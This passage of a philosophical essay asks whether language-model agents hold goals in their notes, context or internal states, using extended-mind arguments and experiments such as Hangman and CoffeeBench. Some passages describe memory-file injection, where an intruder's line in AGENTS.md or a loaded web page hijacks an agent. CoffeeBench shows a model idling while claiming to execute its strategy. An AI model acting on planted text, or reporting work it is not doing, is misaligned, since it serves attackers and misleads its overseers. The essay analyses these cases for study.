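Whether a note meets the constancy condition depends mostly on the scaffold. An agent whose scaffold always loads the street-names line consults its notes more reliably than Otto does. If the line is only in notes.txt, the model may never open the file. As with Otto's forgotten Saturday, a model with nothing about street names in its context has no particular reason to look for a file about them.

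*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines both arrangements. It lets an agent revise its own tools and methods while its model stays fixed. The agent writes a plan, and before each call to the model the scaffold inserts an index of that plan, at most 2,000 characters long, with the current objective, progress, obstacles and next action. For the agent's notes, the scaffold inserts only a list of files, and the model can open the ones it needs. A goal in the plan's index would therefore meet the constancy condition, while the same goal in a note might not.

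The access condition is easier to satisfy, since opening a file takes one tool call, about as much trouble as finding a page in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and say that she still believes what she can retrieve. They would be more reluctant to say so if she struggled to retrieve it and only sometimes succeeded. An agent that must search four hundred files for a plan it has no other record of is closer to that second case. Temporary gaps in access don't matter much, however. Otto keeps his beliefs when he can't read his notebook in the dark or in the shower, just as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep. Closing the program overnight would not by itself end the agent's goal, provided the note will be available when it is next relevant.

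Whether an agent endorses its notes depends on both the scaffold and the model. Zhang and colleagues describe notes in AgentEvolver as fallible references with less authority than instructions. They point out that a model's repeated claim of success is not independent evidence, and they want notes to preserve the source and scope of an observation so that it can be questioned later. Clark's version of the condition requires that a person usually accept what they retrieve without critical scrutiny and trust it about as much as a clear memory, as Otto does with his notebook. An agent that followed Zhang and colleagues' advice would treat its notes more like a colleague's report. But a model might act on a note immediately, even if the scaffold labels it as fallible.

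Kim Sterelny, whose criticism of the extended mind Clark discusses, argues that diaries and similar tools are in a shared space where other people can deceive or sabotage their users. People therefore check these tools in ways that they don't check signals inside their own bodies. Clark replies that people don't vet everything they perceive, and that a tool they use without vetting could still count as part of the mind. Agents often keep files in shared project folders, where a colleague or an attacker could add a line. Training a model to distrust such files would make the agent safer, but would also weaken the case for counting the files as part of its mind.

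The street-names line partly meets the condition of past endorsement, because the model output the command that wrote it to the file, much as Otto writes his own entries. Nobody knows whether anything in the agent was conscious at the time, so the line can pass only if the word "consciously" is dropped from the condition. The memories that Codex extracts in the background are a harder case, because the scaffold may later load a sentence that the main model never wrote or accepted.

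Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. The question is harder to leave open for goals. Suppose an intruder adds a line to AGENTS.md, the scaffold loads it every day, and the model acts on it without hesitation. The line meets the conditions of constancy, access and endorsement. Unless past endorsement is also required, the line would count as the agent's own intention, although most people would say that someone had hijacked the agent. Past endorsement may be optional for beliefs, since a true belief can guide action well whatever its origin. The requirement is hard to drop for self-set goals, because a goal's origin is what makes it self-set.

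### Who plays Otto?

Otto wants to see the exhibition before he opens the notebook, and he opens it himself. It is unclear which part of a language-model agent corresponds to Otto.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) faced this problem with a system they built, described in *ChatGPT, extended*. The system, Digital Andy, answers questions in the manner of Andy Clark. They collected 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, and split the text in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 sections. An embedding model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for pieces with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs or 5 closest sections, and adds them to the prompt it sends to the model. Their tests used a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation.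 It leaves the model's weights unchanged, as happens when an agent reads its notes.

Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the model under four conditions. In two, it received retrieved text, either paragraphs or sections. In the other two, it received none, and its system prompt told it either to be a helpful assistant or to impersonate Clark. As a helpful assistant, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With either kind of retrieved text, it correctly identified Otto from the thought experiment. It also did so without retrieved text when told to impersonate Clark, probably because its training data had included Clark's work. It correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when given paragraphs. Smart and colleagues judged the answers themselves, using one response per question, so the comparison is informal.

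This result raised a doubt about whether an external store can extend a model that already has the information. Smart and colleagues think it can, if the model uses what it retrieves. Similarly, a notebook could extend Inga's mind even if she could have remembered the museum's address, provided she acted on what she read instead of ignoring it. Digital Andy does appear to use the retrieved text. When it had this text, the model impersonating Clark connected the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing, a theory of the brain prominent in Clark's work. It failed to do so without the text.

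Smart and colleagues found it harder to deal with the fact that the model does not look anything up itself. The app receives the question, searches the store, builds the prompt and collects the answer. They ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended thinking, when the model could equally be part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although they say in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much the problem matters. Systems in which the model itself triggers the search would avoid the problem.

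Many current agents are systems of this kind, because their models open files through tool calls. Yet this test conflicts with the constancy condition. When the model opens notes.txt, it starts the retrieval, as Otto does, but in many sessions it may never open the file. When the scaffold loads AGENTS.md, the text is always there, but the model did nothing to fetch it. The test may be too strict, because people don't retrieve all their memories on purpose. The sight of a postbox can remind someone to post a letter, and the intention is still theirs. The process that brings up the memory is also part of the person. If the scaffold is part of the agent, then the process that loads AGENTS.md is part of the agent too.

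But then the whole agent is in Otto's role, and there may be nothing for the notes to extend. The model alone has some claim to that role, because training has given it lasting dispositions, such as a tendency to help with requests, but its claim is weaker for particular projects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubted that a model without a surrounding program has desires stable enough to make it an agent. If they are right, nothing had goals until someone added the scaffold and its files. The model, scaffold and notes would together form one system with goals, and the notes would be an ordinary part of it, as Inga's memory is an ordinary part of her. "Extended mind" would be the wrong name for this, since there was no smaller mind to extend. Anyone who takes this view avoids having to explain how a mind can cross a boundary, but still has to show that the whole system has a mind, which everyone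 accepts from the start in Otto's case.

### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing coupling with constitution. A process can depend on something without including it. A gardener's plans depend on the weather forecast, but the forecast is not part of the gardener's mind.

Adams and Aizawa give two reasons for excluding notebooks from the mind in the 2001 paper that Clark answers. The first is that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, get their meaning only from conventions for reading them. Clark doubts that this distinction is clear, and argues that even if it is, a mind can contain both kinds of meaning. For example, someone who solves a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles is using a conventional diagram, and the imagined diagram is part of their thinking. He also imagines Martians born with a memory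 that stores pictures of printed words, and expects nobody to deny that this store is part of a Martian's mind. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve meaning that does not come from convention.

This objection would exclude much more than an agent's notes. Nearly everything in a coding agent's context is text with conventional meaning, including any reasoning the model has written out. If conventional meaning kept notes.txt out of the agent's mind, it would keep out that text as well. Nothing mental would then last from one step to the next except the weights and any cached values. Some people accept that conclusion, but they need a better reason for it than the fact that the text is in English.

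Adams and Aizawa also argue that no unified science could cover such a mixed system. Human memory follows regularities, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. They see little chance of finding laws that also cover notebooks, photo albums and tattoos. Clark replies that only research can settle what scientists can usefully study together, and that the processes inside the head may be just as varied.

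The mixture is less extreme in an agent, because the model processes a loaded note like any other text in its context. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that how well a model retrieves information from a long context depends on where the information appears. This pattern should hold for loaded notes and everything else the model receives, but it would not hold for a file that hasn't been loaded. This reply therefore supports counting the copy in the context as part of the agent's mind much more than it supports counting the copy on the disk.

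Clark agrees that a notebook alone is not a cognitive system, but points out that a single neuron is not one either. He argues that what counts is the part each plays in the whole system. Keith Butler objects that the brain always has final control over what a person does. Clark answers that if only the frontal lobes had final control, the same reasoning would limit the mind to the frontal lobes. Likewise, a model may select every action an agent takes without being the only part of the agent that matters to its goals. But Adams and Aizawa are right that influence alone does not make something part of a mind. A user's request influences an agent as strongly as any note, and only further conditions, such as the four above, could distinguish the two.

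Embedded cognition, a more cautious position, keeps the mind inside the organism but accepts that thinking depends heavily on things outside it. On this view, Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street after he looks it up. Clark calls this explanation the "Otto 2-step". He replies that one could also say Inga believes only that her memory contains the address, and forms a belief about the museum after consulting it. That extra step is needless in explaining what Inga does, and Clark thinks it is just as needless for Otto, who uses his notebook without thinking about it.

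An agent's log can help decide between the two descriptions. Suppose the model lists the files in a folder, opens notes.txt, comments that an earlier session seems to have planned a catalogue of old maps, and then follows the plan. The two-step description, in which the model looks up the plan and then acts on it, is accurate here. If the scaffold had already loaded the line and the model's first output was a search for old maps, the log would show no separate lookup step. A defender of embedded cognition could still call the loaded line an input to the model, like an instruction that a person reads. But this treats the model as Otto, and it is doubtful whether the model had any goals of its own for the input to serve.

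### How far a mind could spread

Clark and Chalmers use their conditions to let a notebook count as part of a mind without also counting a library or the internet. When Clark applies the three conditions he kept, Otto's notebook passes but a book in a home library does not. Searching Google on a phone also fails, because people do not automatically believe what they find. Other people usually fail too, though Clark allows rare exceptions. Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

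The worry is more serious for agents because they can access information so easily. A coding agent with a shell can open almost any file on a machine in one step, and often web pages too, so the access condition excludes very little. Constancy excludes most of these files, since the agent rarely consults them. Endorsement should exclude web pages, but only if the model doesn't automatically accept what it reads. If an agent loads the same public web page every morning and its model follows any instruction in its context, the page would meet all three of Clark's conditions and count as part of the agent's mind because the model accepts text uncritically.

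Requiring past endorsement would prevent this, which is another reason to keep that requirement for agents. A stored goal would then belong to an agent only if the agent had written or adopted it, could rely on having it when needed, and acted on it without reconsidering it. The line about street names could meet this standard in a file that the scaffold loads every morning, but probably not in notes.txt, where the agent first wrote it.

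## Is a goal held only in context worked out afresh at every step?

An agent writes "catalogue the town's old street names" in its context, and forty steps later it is still searching for old maps. On the *re-derivation view*, only the text of the goal lasts from one step to the next. At each step the model processes its context and arrives at the search for maps again. This conflicts with what seems the natural description, that the agent has kept its goal all along.

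### What the view claims

The view starts from the fact that each output *a* is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the weights θ and the context *h*. Let *z* be any other fact about the run so far, such as which projects the model nearly chose at step 1. Then

$$P(a_t \mid \theta, h_t, z) = P(a_t \mid \theta, h_t)$$

Once the weights and the context are known, learning *z* does not improve predictions of the next output. The scaffold's sampling settings also affect the output, but they contain no record of the run.

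Imagine two agents with the same model and settings. One has worked on street names for forty steps. The other has just started, but a researcher has copied the first agent's entire list of messages into its context. Both have the same probabilities for step 41, so the first agent's history of pursuing the goal makes no difference to what either does next.

Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines a score for each possible next token, and a selection rule then picks one. Two runs with identical histories therefore put the model in the same state. If the runs first differ in the random draw, that difference is no evidence that the model had already made different choices.

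This leaves only the weights and the context as places where a goal could be held. To show that they don't hold it, defenders of the re-derivation view also have to explain what keeping a goal would involve, and why repeatedly processing the same stored sentence doesn't count.

### Cached internal states

The word "afresh" is not quite accurate, because a model processing new tokens uses its internal states for earlier ones, and providers often cache those states. At step 41, the model may still be using the states it computed for the street-names sentence at step 1, without having processed that sentence again.

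Defenders of the view can reply that the cache adds no information, since the model can recompute the same states from the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

Even so, later steps depend on the model's internal states and not directly on the words, as Anthropic researchers showed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a direction in these states that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and asked it to report what it detected. While the model processed the user's message, they added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", to its states without changing the text. In most trials the model named the concept, but only when it reached the point in its reply where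 it reported the thought.

The states can also contain information that the text does not. In another test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through a word of that sentence, the states pointed first to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven". Similarly, the states for the street-names line may already include something about maps or archives that the line doesn't mention.

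All of this is consistent with the equation. In a normal run nobody alters the states, so they depend only on the text and the weights. If the provider had thrown away the altered states and recomputed them, "lightning" would have disappeared. But the experiment does bear on where a goal is while the agent is working. If a desire is a representation with causal powers, as Fodor held, then the cached states are a better candidate than the printed sentence, because later processing uses them. They are a poor candidate for holding a goal over a longer period, because they can't be more durable than the text the model would have to rebuild them from.

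### Choices that nobody wrote down

If only text carries a choice from one call to the next, a model that "thinks of" something without writing it down should have nothing to remember. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made this point in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person in the first role picks an object and sticks to it, but they argued that a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. Each new answer reduces the set of objects that still fit.

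Shanahan and colleagues proposed a simple check for whether a chatbot in a guessing game has chosen an object at the start. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the guesser has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues thought the character a chatbot plays is likewise not fixed at the start, and compared the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script. They also noted that the shortcoming is easy to fix, for instance by having the chatbot record the object in a monologue hidden from the user.

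Shkolnikov ran a stricter version on two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", so every run had the same transcript up to that point. When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. The models were far more consistent when the choice was in the text. In a second condition, the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability. In a third, Shkolnikov let the models pick at random and put each pick into the later history, and they favoured their own pick in about 99% of cases.

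Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a hidden choice without asking the model to reveal it. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. A model that had really picked one number, and answered honestly, would satisfy

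$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

even if it picked some numbers more often than others. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they nearly always answered no. A few came close to 1, but that alone doesn't show that they had picked a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0 with two.

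Their other two experiments are harder to interpret. In one, GPT-4o played a version of twenty questions with physical objects and contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. Only 13.5% of games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, the average fell slightly, to 68 questions, and the share of games reaching 250 rose only to 21%. Adding a correct ranking of the objects by size, weight and so on raised these figures to 88 questions and 27.5%. The model still failed most games even when its context contained everything it needed, so this experiment doesn't reveal much about hidden choices.

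The last experiment used a number trick. The model had to think of four numbers and rearrange them over several turns, setting one aside along the way. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left always matches the one it set aside. Without written reasoning, no model passed more than 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, passed all 150 trials. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text worked as a scratchpad.

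That seems right, but the model may have used the scratchpad only at the end. The last message asked for both numbers at once, so DeepSeek-R1 could have invented four numbers at that point, run through every step, and reported two matching answers. In the simpler guessing game, its sum was 0.64. Each conversation there contained only one question, so inventing a number late could not make the separate answers add up. The re-derivation view would predict this pattern, because a model can invent a consistent past within one output, but separate outputs will agree only if something written connects them.

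A model can still settle on a choice before stating it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action an agent favours at successive points in its written reasoning. The favoured action changed six times on average before it stopped changing, typically around the middle of the reasoning. In 37% of decisions, it had stopped changing before the reasoning first mentioned an action as the decision. But this happened within one stretch of reasoning, where each sentence was input for the next, so it is not evidence that an unstated choice can last beyond the call.

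### Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turn the twenty-questions argument into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and reveals where each correctly guessed letter occurs. Suppose the letters so far are "_ _ z z", which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses "a". The host must fill in the second letter if the word is "jazz" and say no if it is "fuzz". A model that receives only the public conversation has the same context in both cases, and so the same probabilities for its reply. No such model, however large or capable, can be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

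The proof overlooks choices that are fixed by a model's weights. A model that chose "jazz" in every game would always answer consistently without a private memory, because its weights would supply the word. The public conversation can't preserve a choice that might have gone differently with the same history. An agent's general tendency to be helpful could therefore last from step to step without any notes, but the street-names project could not, since another random draw might have produced a project on storm drains.

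To test the claim, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play against four open models. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that included the revealed word and usually all fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed, and had not given the word away earlier. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory. The percentages that passed include these:

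| What the model received at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten when the model chose to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

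All four models write reasoning before they answer, so they could have picked a word in that reasoning on the first turn. The scaffold discarded the reasoning between turns in the first row of the table, as standard chat interfaces do, and kept it in the second. With the same weights, GPT-OSS 20B passed 2% of its games when the reasoning was discarded and 94% when it was kept.

Discarding the reasoning also removes its traces from the cached states. The states computed as the model writes its public reply depend on the reasoning before it, so they may carry some information about "jazz". Once the scaffold cuts the reasoning, the text differs from that point on, so the provider computes new states from what remains. If a provider kept the old states, the model would have a memory that wasn't in the text, and the equation would need another term for it.

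Keeping all the reasoning takes many tokens, so Baldelli and colleagues recommend short private notes with sections for goals and plans, facts, and current inferences. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. Four existing memory systems, which mostly retrieve what someone has already said in the conversation, passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman games. The notes were more reliable when the scaffold required an update every turn than when it left updates to the model. In a harder game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, notes rewritten every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness, improved only from 12% to 18%.

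These games forbid the model to state its choice openly, whereas a coding agent can usually write its goals down. The games are evidence about the part of a goal that the agent leaves unwritten, which can be large. "Catalogue the town's old street names" doesn't specify how old a name must be or whether demolished streets count. If the model chose names from before 1900 in reasoning that the scaffold then discarded, later steps have to decide again from the record. Several versions of the project would fit what the agent has done so far, just as several objects can fit the answers given in twenty questions, and different steps could follow different versions.

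### What keeping an intention involves

A written goal can be available to the agent at every step. Whether that means the agent keeps the goal depends on what keeping a goal requires. Philosophers and computer scientists proposed answers to that question long before language models existed.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions resist reconsideration. Someone who has decided to fly to Lisbon in June doesn't ask each morning whether to go. They work out how to get to the airport and turn down invitations that would clash with the trip, though they might reconsider if a strike closed the airport. Without this resistance, people with limited time to think could hardly carry out any plan that took more than a day.

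An agent can store a plan and still reconsider it before acting. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a chat system that keeps a queue of messages to send later. If a user mentions that they have an interview the next day, the system might schedule a message wishing them luck. Before sending any message, the system reconsiders it in light of everything that has happened since, so that it doesn't wish someone luck for an interview that has been cancelled. This is a sensible way to handle messages, but the queued items are closer to proposals than to intentions, because the system decides again each time whether to send them.

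Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a more formal standard in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has *p* as a *persistent goal* if:

1. It believes that *p* is not true now.
2. It has the goal that *p* will be true later.
3. It will not drop this goal before it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

They considered this too stubborn for most purposes, so they also defined a version that lets the agent give up the goal if it stops believing a further condition that was its reason for the goal. For example, the agent might have taken on the street-names project only because it believed nobody had given it a task.

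van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate the lack of persistence with Bobby, a household robot. Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone asks it to clean the house, and is about to start mopping when a third person asks it to clear snow off a car. Nothing gets finished. Bobby understands each request and acts on it at once, but every new request displaces the one before.

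Suppose the street-names agent comes across a folder of complaints about storm drains at step 20. By Bratman's standard, the agent has an intention if it carries on with street names without treating the choice of project as open. If the model weighs the two projects from scratch and happens to favour street names again, it has only made the same decision twice. The persistent-goal definition is less demanding because it doesn't specify how the agent avoids dropping the goal. An agent could decide again at every step and still satisfy the definition, provided it never decided otherwise before believing that the catalogue was finished or impossible.

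Random draws make it difficult for an agent to stay with a project over a long run. If the agent had a 99% chance of staying with the project at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of staying for 100 steps would be only about 37%. But the steps aren't independent. Each search for maps adds more text about street names to the context, which probably makes another search more likely.

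That tendency could produce long stretches of steady work without any commitment. The difference should show at the end of the project, when an agent with a persistent goal can stop once it believes the catalogue is complete, while one that only continues the pattern in its context may go on searching. Removing the maps from the folder would also help tell the two apart.

van Zee and colleagues suggest a different division of labour. Following the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, they separate the planner, which reasons about what to do, from a database of beliefs and intentions. An intention in the database is an action with a time attached, and the database has to keep its contents coherent. If Bobby intends to cook for guests and learns that they aren't coming, the intention to cook has to go, along with any plans that relied on it. On this design it makes sense to say that the database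 holds the intentions, because it does some of the work of maintaining them. A file like notes.txt does none of that work. If someone deleted every map of the town, the line about street names would stay as it was until a model noticed the problem.

### The same goal from the same record

Those who think an agent's goals last can accept the re-derivation view's whole account of the mechanism. Perhaps holding a goal just is being disposed to arrive at it again whenever it becomes relevant. A person who intends to fly to Lisbon doesn't think about the trip while asleep, and in the morning the brain has to produce the thought again from a stored trace. If working a goal out again from a trace meant that an agent had not kept it, people would keep very few of their goals.

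This reply fits the experiments well. In Shkolnikov's "DONE" games, the same record led to many different answers, so the model had no disposition to give any particular one. When the context included the choice, the model gave the same answer almost every time. Anyone with access to an agent could measure its goals by restarting it many times from the same saved context and counting how often it resumes work on street names.

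Being disposed to act on a record when given it is not enough to make a goal the agent's own. A calculator is disposed to show 4 whenever someone enters 2 + 2, but it doesn't hold the number 4 in the meantime. A helpful stranger who picked up Otto's notebook might follow the entry about the exhibition every time they read it, without having had any such plan beforehand. The record must also belong to the agent, as the notebook belongs to Otto, so the relevant disposition is again that of the whole running system, not of the model or the file alone.

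The reply also has to consider more than one record. If the agent returns to street names from an exact copy of its context, but abandons them when someone adds a line saying storm drains are interesting too, it holds the goal only weakly. Resistance to reconsideration can be understood as a broader disposition to arrive at the same goal from many slightly different records and to leave it only for a good reason. On this reading, an agent could meet Bratman's standard to a greater or lesser degree, even though its model processes text at every step. The re-derivation view is right that no hidden state carries the goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no goal between steps.

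### Does a past decision matter?

Bratman thought that a past decision puts some rational pressure on what a person does now. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, who both defended *time-slice rationality* in 2015 publications, deny this. On their view, what it is rational for a person to believe or do at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time. Past attitudes matter only indirectly, for instance through what the person now remembers about them. Hedden adds that people should treat their own past opinions much as they would treat someone else's.

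One of Hedden's reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine scanned someone and built two perfect copies, philosophers would disagree about which copy, if either, was the original person. It would be odd if the copies had to settle that dispute before knowing what it was rational to do. A language-model agent is easy to duplicate, because anyone can copy its context and start two runs from it. On the time-slice view, both runs should treat the street-names line as evidence that an earlier process with similar information concluded that the project was worth doing.

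Hedden and Moss's time-slice rationality concerns the norms that apply to people, who plainly do have lasting attitudes, so it doesn't support the re-derivation view as a description of agents. It does imply that an agent can decide again at every step without being any less rational for it.

Critics object that someone who never gives weight to past decisions could switch back and forth between two equally good projects and finish neither, much as Bobby did. A time-slice theorist can answer that switching takes extra effort, and that anyone who knows this already has a reason to continue. After forty steps of work on street names, the model will need less effort to finish that catalogue than to start on the drains. But it has this reason only if its context records the work. If a summary mentioned both projects but left out the progress on street names, the model would have no reason to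 prefer that project, even with half the catalogue already on the disk.

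## Do to-do lists and reflection loops shape an agent's goals or only record them?

Suppose the street-names agent has "search the parish registers" on its to-do list and then searches them. The entry may have caused the search, or the model may have been going to search them anyway and the entry only recorded that. To find out, someone would have to change the list, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently.

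### Restating the goal at every step

The simplest change is to have the agent repeat its goal. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) adds this to ReAct, a common design in which the model outputs a thought and then an action at each step. The model first restates the goal, then lists its current state (where it is, what it is carrying and where it has looked) before outputting the thought and action. In one household task, a step began with the goal "Put a clean tomato in fridge" and ended with the action "take tomato 1".

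The restated goal adds no information, because the task is already in the context. But it puts a fresh copy of the goal just before the action. If *g* is the restated goal, *s* the state, *r* the thought and *u* the action, the model draws its action from

$$P(u_t \mid h_t, g_t, s_t, r_t) \quad \text{instead of ReAct's} \quad P(u_t \mid h_t, r_t)$$

where *h* is the context at the start of the step. The fresh copy can help because models often make poor use of text far back in a long context.

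Rozanov and Rei tested five open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) in three text environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, Webshop simulates online shopping, and Textcraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. The models' average score rose from 58% to 66% in ALFWorld, from 26% to 28% in Webshop and from 23% to 31% in Textcraft. In ALFWorld, they also tested gpt-3.5, which rose from 64% to 77%, gpt-4o-mini, which rose from 68% to 72%, and Mixtral 8x22B, which rose from 73% to 84%. All eight models are old by 2026 standards.

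These figures compare whole designs, so they don't isolate the effect of the restated goal. To measure that effect, Rozanov and Rei removed parts of the output one at a time. The table gives the average score of the five open models, in per cent, without and then with the restated goal.

| What else the model output | ALFWorld | Webshop | Textcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 51 → 63 | 19 → 24 | 27 → 26 |
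| Thought and action | 58 → 65 | 26 → 18 | 23 → 30 |
| State and action | 51 → 56 | 31 → 29 | 22 → 21 |
| State, thought and action | 58 → 66 | 18 → 28 | 34 → 31 |

Restating the goal helped in every ALFWorld comparison, but in only two of four for Webshop and one of four for Textcraft. In ALFWorld, restating the goal without any reasoning (63%) did better than reasoning without restating the goal (58%). Reminders may matter more in longer runs, since ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps and Webshop only 15, but Textcraft allows 40 and restating the goal hardly helped there. Each environment had only 100 to 134 tasks, so differences of a few points may be noise.

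The ALFWorld result is still good evidence that a written goal can affect what an agent does. It also refines the re-derivation view, because the effect depends on where the goal appears in the context as well as whether it appears. Two agents with the same goal in their contexts could therefore pursue it with different reliability.

### Plans that the scaffold carries out

A to-do list usually contains steps as well as a goal. How much those steps constrain the agent depends partly on how often the scaffold lets the model change them.

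*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning when an agent can't see its whole surroundings. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, for example to the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects one of its actions.

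They tested both in a modified ALFWorld and in Coin Collector, a game in which the agent must fetch a coin from one of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. In half of the designs the model wrote the actions itself. In the other half it wrote a formal description of the rooms and objects, and a conventional planning program worked out the actions.

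Conservative and aggressive agents succeeded about equally often. Conservative agents usually had far fewer rejected actions but called the model more often. In Coin Collector, some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics about the layout, such as room 3 being west of room 8 in 83% of cases. These agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Aggressive agents without the statistics saved few calls and failed much more often.

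Huang, Cao and colleagues use "commitment" to mean how far a plan goes beyond what the agent has observed, a level that each agent's instructions set in advance. They didn't test whether an agent keeps to its plan when a more attractive option turns up, which is closer to what Bratman meant by commitment. Yet the aggressive design produces some of the resistance to reconsideration that he described, because the scaffold executes the planned actions in order and doesn't call the model again until the plan ends or an action fails. In such a design the list causes the agent's actions, but the scaffold keeps the agent to its plan. The model might have chosen differently if the scaffold had called it after each action.

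The study also shows how a guess can be recorded as fact in an agent's notes. Models that wrote formal descriptions often entered likely room connections as certain, and did so more often when the probability was higher. Their instructions partly required this, since an aggressive agent has to fill every gap. But the finished description didn't distinguish guesses from observations, so if an agent saved it for later use, a model reading it couldn't tell which connections had been observed.

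### Sound plans that lead to nothing

Most coding agents call the model again after every action or two, so a plan affects what the agent does only if the model keeps choosing actions that fit it, and sometimes it doesn't.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 days of trade between six coffee firms, each run by an agent that was supposed to earn as much as possible. The model under test ran one of the two roasters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the other five firms. Five of the seven models tested took some action every day. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, spent about 40 days on average doing nothing but calling the tool that ends the day. It lost $630 on average, while GPT-5.5 earned $3,109 and a program that only waited lost $2,765.

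Haiku became inactive on day 26 of one run, day 66 of another and day 25 of a third, and stayed inactive until the end of each. On day 26 of the first of these runs, it noted its stock and cash and wrote that the remaining 64 days would "focus on executing the established strategy". Then it called the tool to wait for the next day. For the rest of the run it made no trades and answered no messages, although it kept writing coherent assessments. Sugiura and colleagues call this pattern *idle drift*.

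The plan to carry out the strategy and the decision to wait were in the same output, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Sugiura and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest that a long context may have changed the model's behaviour, or that it had become too cautious, perhaps to save tokens. The text from day 26 does mention how many tokens the agent had used. They saw the pattern in only one model, over three runs, so it may not be common.

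Haiku's plans may have contributed to the waiting as well as recording it. The text from day 26 described the business as "operating at peak efficiency", which is a reason to leave it alone. The phrase "executing the established strategy" didn't specify a sale to make or a customer to contact. After a week of waiting, the context also contained a week of identical actions, which may have made another one more likely. Someone could test this by restarting the agent from the same saved context with one sentence changed, for example to "offer 20 kg of roasted coffee to the first retailer today".

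A more specific entry may not be enough either. *Idle Drift*, a blog essay by Claudius that is presented as the work of an AI agent, gives an unverified example of an agent that starts up about once an hour and reads notes from earlier sessions. Small tasks stayed on its "next time" list for as many as six sessions because each time the model agreed that they needed doing, then did something else. The agent's instructions now require it to start with any task that takes under 30 minutes and has been on the list three times. The essay describes one task the agent completed under this rule but gives no measurements.

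A list entry causes action if the agent would have acted differently without it. In the aggressive design, entries cause action because the scaffold executes them. In ReAct, StateAct and CoffeeBench, the model had to choose each action, so an entry's effect depended on how the model tended to respond to it. "Put a clean tomato in fridge" describes a result the agent hasn't reached, which the model can compare with its current state, while "Executing the established strategy" describes no such result. That difference may explain why only one of these texts helped, but StateAct and CoffeeBench used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested the two kinds of wording side by side.

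### How Reflexion works

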